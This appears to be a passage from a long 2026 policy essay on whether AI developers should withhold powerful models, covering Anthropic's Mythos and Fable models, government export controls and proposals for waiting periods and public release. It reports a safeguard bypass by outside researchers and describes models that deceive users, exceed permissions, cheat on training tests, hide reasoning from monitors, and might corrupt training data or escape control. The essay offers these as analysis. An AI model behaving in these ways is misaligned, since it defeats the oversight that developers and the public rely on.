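Meanwhile, OpenAI was catching up. It put GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). By 22 June an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI would probably have closed the gap whatever Anthropic did, but Anthropic lost the chance to sell to everyone while it was ahead. Its lead on this test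 lasted less than three months.

The danger claim may also have hurt Anthropic. The company had publicly called the model a threat to national security, so it had weak grounds to object when the government treated it as one. Fable 5 did not return to the public until 1 July. Stratechery notes that cynics found it odd that Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

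A decision that loses a company revenue can also bring it customers. In February Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited military use of its models, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. The company said in court that this would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Immediately afterwards, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, with a reported million new users a day (Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*). Anthropic may well have acted on principle, but an outsider who saw only the lost contracts would have overestimated its net financial loss.

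### When withholding counts as evidence

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone making the claim falsely would not benefit from the act. The cost must be harder for a bluffer to justify than for an honest party, so a large cost alone is not enough. The idea has a long history in the study of war. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the problem that a party cannot credibly reveal private information when others know it would gain by misrepresenting that information.

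Withholding a model is some evidence that the company believes it is dangerous. The company loses sales by withholding any model, but if the model is dangerous, it also avoids being blamed for a disaster. It therefore has less reason to withhold a harmless model, unless it gets something else in return, such as publicity.

Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. Of 200 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 100 harmless. If firms withhold 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, 90 of the 100 withheld models are dangerous, so learning that a firm has withheld a model should raise the outsider's estimate that it is dangerous from 50% to 90%. Now suppose firms want the publicity and withhold 60% of the harmless models instead of 10%. Then 90 of the 150 withheld models are dangerous, and the estimate rises only to 60%.

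The odds after the news equal the odds before it times the ratio of the first rate to the second. That ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. In the table, the first rate stays at 90%, while the second rate and the starting estimate vary.

| Harmless models withheld | Starting estimate 20% | Starting estimate 50% | Starting estimate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% | 92% |
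| 60% | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

This explains why Willison and the cynics disagreed about the same announcement. Willison had already heard maintainers describe getting many good bug reports made with AI, so he thought the danger claim was likely before the announcement. Someone who gave it a 20% chance beforehand and suspects a publicity stunt would be right to raise that only to 27%.

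The second rate covers every reason for withholding a harmless model, including honest mistakes. Alexander defends Amodei's sincerity by noting that he discussed the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside technology. But Alexander also describes him at OpenAI as almost paranoid with worry and constantly warning colleagues against releasing what they had built. Someone that worried is less likely to be bluffing but more likely to raise false alarms, such as the one over GPT-2, which OpenAI held back while Amodei worked there.

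A shortage of computing power would also raise the rate, since a firm that cannot serve a model has little to lose by calling it dangerous. Internal messages that discussed the announcement mainly as a sales opportunity would raise it too. The rate would fall if the firm published its threshold for withholding before it tested the model, because withholding a model that fell below the threshold would then mean breaking its word. It would also fall if sales forecasts showed that the firm had computing power to spare and expected large revenue from a general launch, or if the firm had a record of releasing impressive models without a danger claim. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of announcing Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was a modest upgrade, so its release is weak evidence of how the company would treat a harmless model that was a big advance.

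Publicity is a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Few customers want a model that deceives them and exceeds its permissions, so a firm would gain little by falsely describing its product that way. A better explanation is that the model was disappointing, especially with a successor only seven weeks away. Calling the problem a safety concern may have been more flattering than admitting that the model was not good enough.

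*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an earlier attempt to apply the idea of costly signals to AI companies. It defines these signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down, and lists four kinds. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, bear a cost at the start, bear costs in instalments later, or bear an upfront cost that it may eventually recover. One of the report's examples is Anthropic's decision to delay its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something comparable. The report counts the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

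By this definition, the Mythos decision was a rather weak signal. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class eventually, and it had set no threshold or date, so it broke no promise by selling Fable 5 in June. The decision cost Anthropic sales, but publicity and paid access offset that loss by an unknown amount.

Warnings from departing employees can be easier to trust because these employees have no product to sell. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", also likely gave up millions. Their willingness to lose this money is good evidence that they believe what they say about AI in general, but not that a particular model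 is dangerous.

### The reply to the cynics

None of this makes the danger claim false. A locksmith who says your lock is defective and offers to replace it has an obvious motive, but may still be right. Altman's interest in embarrassing a competitor also does not make him wrong.

In this case, the selling point and the danger are also largely the same ability. A model that finds thousands of serious flaws is valuable to banks and criminals for the same reason, so a true claim of danger would also be expected to bring good publicity. Bluffing about that ability would have been risky, because partners such as Google and Microsoft had the model and plenty of people who could tell whether it found flaws in their software. The partners could not tell from their own use how much damage strangers would do with the model, so that is what the seller could most safely exaggerate.

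Stratechery is sympathetic to the cynics but considers Anthropic's cautious rollout justified and its safety reasons sincere. It compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. It warns that brilliant people who are convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything. A company that believes in its precautions and profits from them also has little reason to ask whether they are necessary.

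On my Om suspects that Anthropic is being more calculated, and admits to danger so that it will look like the one honest company and seem not to need outside checks. The admission may have that effect on some people, but it shouldn't, because when a company says its own product could do serious harm, its customers, its competitors and the government all have more reason to ask for proof.

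## The objection that a company should not be the one to decide

Some critics accept that Mythos Preview was dangerous and that Anthropic was sincere, but still think the company should not have been the one to decide whether to release it. Their first complaint is that a company may decide badly, now or in the future. Their second is that a company has no right to decide for everyone else, even when it decides well. A long record of good judgement would answer the first complaint but not the second.

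### Relying on goodwill

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in April, makes the first complaint, though it calls Anthropic's choices reasonable. It objects that no regulator could have required those choices, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from selling the model. The next developer of a model with similar abilities may release it at once, or publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with one of its models in January 2025.

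As a remedy, the article proposes letting regulators pause deployment. Before a developer could offer a model widely, a regulator would test it and keep it off the market if it crossed a threshold of harm set in advance, much as regulators stress-test banks. Governments could enforce this by requiring a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power.

Such a power would protect the public from a reckless release. It would have changed little in April, because Anthropic did not want to release the model. The company would still have chosen the partners, kept the model for its own staff and decided how long to wait.

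Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, gives less weight to good intentions. In September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that he believed Amodei had a conscience and meant what he wrote, but that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf expected the company to revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

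Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, which is not quite fair. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had asked for mandatory outside testing of the strongest models and a government power to block or reverse their release. Karpf answers that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic, such as testing the company already does. That may be true of the testing, but it poorly describes a power to take the company's best product off the market.

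Karpf was writing about the pace of development. Applied to withholding, his argument supports a public power to stop releases better than it supports wider access, because commercial pressure mostly pushes a company to sell. If that pressure distorts Anthropic's judgement, the more likely mistake is releasing a model too early.

### Deciding well without the right to decide

Tanya Verma objects that one firm acts as manufacturer, regulator and appeals court. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, set the conditions of access and handled complaints from anyone who thought it had wrongly excluded them. A hospital software maker left out of Project Glasswing could only ask Anthropic to reconsider. The objection would be fair even if Anthropic had picked exactly the right partners, because even a good decision-maker's rulings should be open to independent appeal.

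One reply is that companies often refuse to sell things. A carmaker's board is unelected, and it can cancel a car without a public hearing. If Anthropic had only declined to sell, the objection would apply equally to many ordinary business decisions.

But Anthropic also chose whose software would get checked first. People who depended on other software bore the risk of waiting and had no say. This choice is closer to deciding who gets a scarce vaccine than to cancelling a car. The objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic's selection of partners than against its refusal to sell to the public.

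The law professor Gilad Abiri gives the fullest account of why good judgement is not enough. His *California Law Review* essay, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), discusses the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January to shape Claude's values, and does not deal with withheld models. He calls the constitution the most sophisticated corporate document on AI governance and does not doubt the company's good faith. But he argues that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy", because explaining a decision makes the company transparent but not accountable to the people who live with the result.

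To show that this matters in practice, Abiri cites an experiment Anthropic helped run. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped with Anthropic's own version by roughly half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

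The experiment shows that the public and a thoughtful company can want different things. It does not establish what the public would have wanted done with Mythos Preview. A similar consultation would have been hard to hold in March, when few people knew the model existed and nobody could safely describe the unfixed flaws. A legislature could, however, decide beforehand what level of ability justifies withholding a model, who picks the partners, and when somebody else must review the decision. A company or an agency could then apply those rules quickly.

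Abiri's other example shows a problem with handing the decision to the state. In February the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but says that legislatures, treaties and the public should determine whether AI identifies bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. But the public institution in this dispute was the Pentagon, and many people who agree with Abiri's principle would have preferred Anthropic's answer.

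### June 2026: the government steps in

The US government spent the spring arguing over whether it should have a settled role in AI model releases. On 21 May the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning to object, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

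President Trump signed a version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other partners got them. Officials could help choose those partners. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models the scheme covered. Under section 3(c), none of this could be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

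Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market by a different route. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

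The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that the method was a grave danger and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying the method amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code.

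According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models had found the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the report revealed a gap in the safeguards but no danger specific to Fable. Anthropic's account is much more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic wanted its product back, and officials did not publish evidence that outsiders could check it against.

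On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, but Glasswing members abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5.

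Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious ways around the safeguards. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

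While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government names and got feedback on them. The Decoder reports a memo in which Altman told staff that approval would be given customer by customer.

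OpenAI's own rules did not require this much caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That left it below the "Critical" threshold in the company's risk framework. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the long-term default, because they kept the model from defenders and other users who needed it.

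OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

OpenAI had limited the model because the government asked, while the government maintained that the choice was OpenAI's. A firm that failed to get access in those two weeks would have struggled to find out who had turned it down, let alone appeal. When Verma complained about Anthropic, it was at least clear who had made the decision.

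### Politics or safety?

Critics could readily explain the June order as retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already named the company a supply-chain risk after the dispute over weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. When the export controls arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and wrote that from Anthropic's point of view the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign. Rozenshtein was then a law professor at the University of Minnesota. He has since joined Anthropic's staff, according to Lawfare, which published his article.

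The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the charge, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and still had to limit its model. Axios' source said officials were worried about any model with abilities like those of Mythos. There is also an innocent explanation for why one company received a legal order and the other a request. OpenAI had been showing the government its plans in advance and agreed to the limits, while Amodei, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, which makes a vendetta less likely.

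None of this rules out spite, and Hegseth's remark makes it hard to dismiss. But outsiders could not have told whether spite was the motive, because the government had published no standard that Fable had failed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would fix it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. It added that without broader safety rules for AI, one-off private orders might be the department's only tool.

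Even the Commerce Department's export-control letter may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreign nationals from every country. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could cite the risk that foreign competitors will distil the model, but the essay considers this a stretch. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible on its face, though the government had never used export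 controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### Is some public check better than none?

Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for an imperfect public check in May, before any of this happened, when they defended the draft order. They acknowledged that a review before release would slow down the developers that took part, and that a secret test would let officials favor some developers over others. CAISI might also be too small to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They still supported the order because the strongest models pose serious cybersecurity threats. Without it, they warned, the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and if it had no orderly process when a serious AI-based attack came, it would improvise one in a panic.

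Their argument supports a settled process, but what happened in June was closer to the improvisation they feared. Bailey (2026) called the result "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had acquired an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

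The check led Anthropic to fix a gap it had considered minor, and gave the government earlier access to future models. But it also took away for 19 days a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, including defenders who had been using it to repair software. If Anthropic's tests were right, and the same help was available from other models throughout, the gains did not justify the interruption. The GPT-5.6 review looks better because it took 13 days, happened before most customers depended on the model, and involved actual testing.

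The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few hands and distract from repairing weak systems, whether a company or the government imposes them. It accepts that the danger is real and that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. But it notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity in the same year that officials were guarding access to Mythos. The paper makes a good case against relying on restrictions for long, but it does not say who should make the decisions that are still needed during the months when a restriction makes sense.

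Being elected gives a government a claim to make that decision that no company has. But when the government made such a decision in June, it did so badly. It gave no public reasons, applied no published standard and offered no clear way to appeal. Critics' main complaints about how Anthropic chose its partners are the same. Moving the decision to the government would fix these problems only if the law required it to publish its reasons and standards and to provide a clear way to appeal.

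### What the law allows

At present the law requires little of anyone before a release. The table covers the rules that matter most for a large American developer.

| Rule | What it asks of the developer | Can a public body block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Disclosure of safety procedures, tests and serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Similar disclosure | No |
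| EU AI Act | Documentation of abilities and steps to reduce systemic risks | Not by routine approval, but the European Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the US government | No |
| US export controls | A licence, where Commerce demands one | In effect, on a disputed legal basis |

SB 53 targets catastrophes, defined as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report what it is doing about risks of that size, but California cannot make the developer stop. Amodei, whose company supported both state laws, describes them as transparency measures and now considers transparency insufficient.

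The EU AI Act goes further by obliging developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with a significant effect on the European market, public safety or society. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much reduction is enough, so the company still decides what risk is acceptable. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act allows fines for refusing. Of the measures in the table, this is the closest to the power Just Security wants, but it works case by case and developers do not need approval before they launch.

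Amodei's proposal resembles US aircraft licensing. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He published the proposal days before the Commerce letter arrived. Under such a law, the government would have had to show that Fable 5 posed an unacceptable risk in light of an outside assessment, and Anthropic could have used the legal standard to contest the decision.

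The proposal, like every rule in the table, is about stopping releases. None of them would let a public body order a company to offer a model it had withheld, and there are good reasons not to want a general power to force dangerous products onto the market. A narrower power could require a developer to share such a model with defenders chosen by a public body. The June executive order comes closest. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the strongest models where appropriate, but it relies on developers to cooperate, so a company could still keep its model to itself.

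## The case for release over private use

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Some critics accept that strangers could do harm with a strong model, but think it is more dangerous for only a few companies to have and use such models.

### Concentration of power as a risk in itself

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. But he thinks the usual remedy of limiting the strongest models to a few private companies is also dangerous, because those companies then decide who can do research with the models and on what. He compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained power from it.

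Konwinski cites Fable 5's hidden limit on help with building language models. Anthropic backed down, but this did not satisfy him, because the company had assumed that the decision was its to make.

Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent. Telephone and computing companies had good reason to build closed networks, but a few engineers chose open standards, and whole industries grew on them. The comparison shows how much a society can gain from an open technology. It is less useful for judging the danger of releasing an AI model, because a networking standard can't find flaws in hospital software by itself, as a model might.

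His argument about safety is stronger. "Safety is error correction", he writes, and medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. A developer's own testers are few and may share the same blind spots. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards despite the testing before launch. But Amazon was already a partner with early access, so the case supports a wider circle of testers more clearly than it supports general access. Aviation also learned much of what it knows from crashes, which is acceptable only if the accidents are small enough to recover from.

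Konwinski wants a research commons, paid for by governments and philanthropists, where scientists from many institutions would have the strongest models and enough computing power to work on them. He does not ask for everything to be open. A commons could restrict access, but somebody would still have to decide whom to admit.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for general access. Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview at the time. The author describes AI development as a repeating cycle in which a company uses a model internally to build a better one, then releases the better one. A catastrophe might happen only after the release, but its cause could lie in the earlier internal work, if a model with bad goals passed them on to its successor, or if a small group inside the company built a successor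 that served only them. A safety check just before release would then come too late. Delay also keeps the public and most of the government ignorant of what AI can do, and keeps useful tools from outside safety researchers. The author thinks that sharing the model with selected partners, as Anthropic did, misses most of the benefits of general release.

According to the post, delaying release helps against misuse for some weeks or months, has unclear effects over one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. The biggest downside of release may be that competitors use the model for their own AI research or train imitations on its answers. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe, though Anthropic never claimed that it did.

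### What employees told Axios

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) gives the fullest account in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some employees wanted to keep these models internal and offer outsiders only products built on them, such as tools for science or office work. Others wanted to stop training new models.

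Their reasons had more to do with controlling the models than with criminals. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting around safety limits. Monitors used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models write out less of this reasoning, and what they write is sometimes misleading. These problems are a concern whoever uses the models, including the company's own staff.

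"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. Anthropic thus concedes much of what the critics say, because withholding a model then deals with only part of the danger. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many employees share their view. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) had warned in September that the competitive culture of the leading companies amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. That is a good reason to discount the employees' predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt what they say they saw in tests.

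Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon confirmed part of the story in an essay of 30 November, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. He also said the company had limited its own use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

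### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for instance by having models write code that filters training data. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

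Under his proposal, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the period much longer. Because each model speeds up work on the next one, the wait would slow the development of every later model.

The effect Amodei wants to limit may already be large. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

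Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The pledge lets it use the model for other work from the first day. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 shows how much pressure AI companies face from competitors and investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period.

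Neither version of the wait would delay AI progress much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

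Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, got a similar result by hand. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He objects most to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

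### Patel's amendment

Under Amodei's proposal, a company could wait out the 90 days without showing the model to any customer. On 2 December the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed changing this so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been on general release for at least 90 days.

Patel begins with the fears Axios had reported. Suppose a company thinks its strongest model is too dangerous to release, because users could trick it into helping with a weapon and monitors might not notice. Patel replies that if alignment and monitoring are that weak, letting the model work on its successor is far more dangerous than releasing it. The successor will be able to do everything the current model can do, and more. If the current model secretly corrupts the training data or leaves weaknesses in the test environment, the next one may escape control altogether.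 He compares the company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous to take to the park, so leaves it at home with a baby.

He then argues that the gap between internal and public models will grow if nobody intervenes. As progress speeds up, a three-month lag means a bigger difference in ability. The lag may also get longer, because a public launch takes a lot of work that research doesn't require, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and cloud providers, and teaching the model to design slides. If new models start to replace whole categories of workers, each launch could also provoke the public and the government, while private research would attract little attention.

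Customers may matter less to the companies as well. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic's own use of Claude had grown from under a tenth of all use in the first half of 2026 to about a third. The fund also estimated that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude took up more than 70% of the company's computing. If so, Anthropic already uses less than 30% of its computing to serve customers.

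Developers also have incentives to release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI both released strong new models in November, and a company that has just sold shares to the public needs revenue. However, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently tolerate some delay, but they might react differently if a company permanently stopped releasing its best models.

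Patel's rule would have made a big difference to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February. A 14-day wait from that date would have ended on 10 March, and a 90-day wait on 25 May. The public got Fable 5, the corresponding model with safeguards, on 9 June, so Patel's 90 days would have ended on 7 September at the earliest. If the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline did not count, Anthropic would have had to wait until 26 September.

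The rule would let a company wait after training before releasing a model. Patel wants developers to use that time to make models honest and build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. He would also let the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to get ahead during the wait.

### Is a model unfit for the public also unfit for research?

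The most questionable claim in Patel's argument is that a company must solve every problem of making a model safe for the public before the model builds its successor. This is true only if every fault that rules out public release also rules out use in research.

A model can be too dangerous to release but suitable for private use. For example, a perfectly obedient model would help anyone who wanted to make a weapon if it were offered to the public, but a small team of trustworthy researchers could use it without that danger. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

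Amodei also treats the problems as separate in his account of the two recent delays. He says Anthropic held back public releases because of its filters against misuse, and limited internal use because of its monitoring and controls. Better filters on the public's requests would not stop a model from tampering with training data.

Patel would answer that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents in a data centre. That is right if both kinds of monitor depend on the same technique, such as reading a model's written reasoning. But a developer can take precautions in its own laboratory that would ruin a public product. It can cut the model off from the internet, record everything it does, and stop work at every alarm until a person has reviewed it.

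| Why the model is unfit for the public | Is it also unfit to build its successor? |
|---|---|
| Criminals would use it for attacks | Not for that reason, if staff are trustworthy and the weights are secure |
| Users can talk it out of its rules | Partly, since hostile text in its research material might do the same |
| It deceives people or exceeds its permissions | Yes, and the stakes are higher |
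| Monitors miss its harmful actions | Yes, if the same methods guard the research |
| It is unfinished as a product | No |

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the danger from attackers, so Patel's claim has little bearing on whether the company could safely use the model itself. The claim does hold for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because it deceived people and went beyond its instructions. A company would need an exceptionally good explanation for using such a model to build its next one.

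Keeping a model private also assumes that the developer's staff can be trusted. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that a small group might use a powerful AI to seize control, and a company's screening of its employees does not protect against its own leaders. Misuse can therefore happen inside the laboratory too, where fewer people could notice it.

A more modest version of the argument does not need the subset claim. AdamYedidia says a developer should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. This seems sensible if research on a successor is the riskier use. Even so, a large group of approved users could try the model first, at less risk than a public release.

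### What 90 days of public use would prove

AdamYedidia, who otherwise likes the proposal, doubts that a period of public use without incidents would be strong evidence that a model can safely be used to build its successor. A model that hides its reasoning from monitors might also behave well for 90 days. And if the public version refused to do AI research, as Patel allows, users would never see how the model behaves in the work that worries him. Users would still find many other faults, and the public would at least know what the companies had.

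The rule could also tempt companies to release too early. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it lost sales. Under Patel's rule it would also have lost the use of the model in research on its successor, which may be worth more than those sales. It would therefore have had a stronger motive to declare weak safeguards good enough. A company could also evade the rule by offering the model at an absurd price or to very few users at a time. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the release was genuine.

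A developer can also meet the objection to private use by neither releasing the model nor using it for research. One reader of *Beware delaying public deployment* commented that its argument implied delaying development and internal use. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, that would be a good result. The case against private use therefore supports release only when the model is safe enough to release, and otherwise supports having the developer stop using it too.

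### Release with safeguards and open weights

Patel is asking for general access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, which is very different from publishing its weights. Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, however, proposed in September in *An open letter to Dario* that companies should have to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Models used only internally would be exempt. He believes this would slow the companies down.

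That exemption would make Patel's problem worse, because a company could protect its most valuable model by never offering it to the public, and would have a strong financial reason to do so. The two rules together would be even more drastic, since a company would have to publish the weights of every model before using it to build the next one.

Open weights would also defeat the safety purpose of a public trial, because the developer could not repair the model's safeguards or withdraw it if users found a serious fault during the 90 days. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June because it still controlled the model.

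## Could outsiders check that the model was dangerous?

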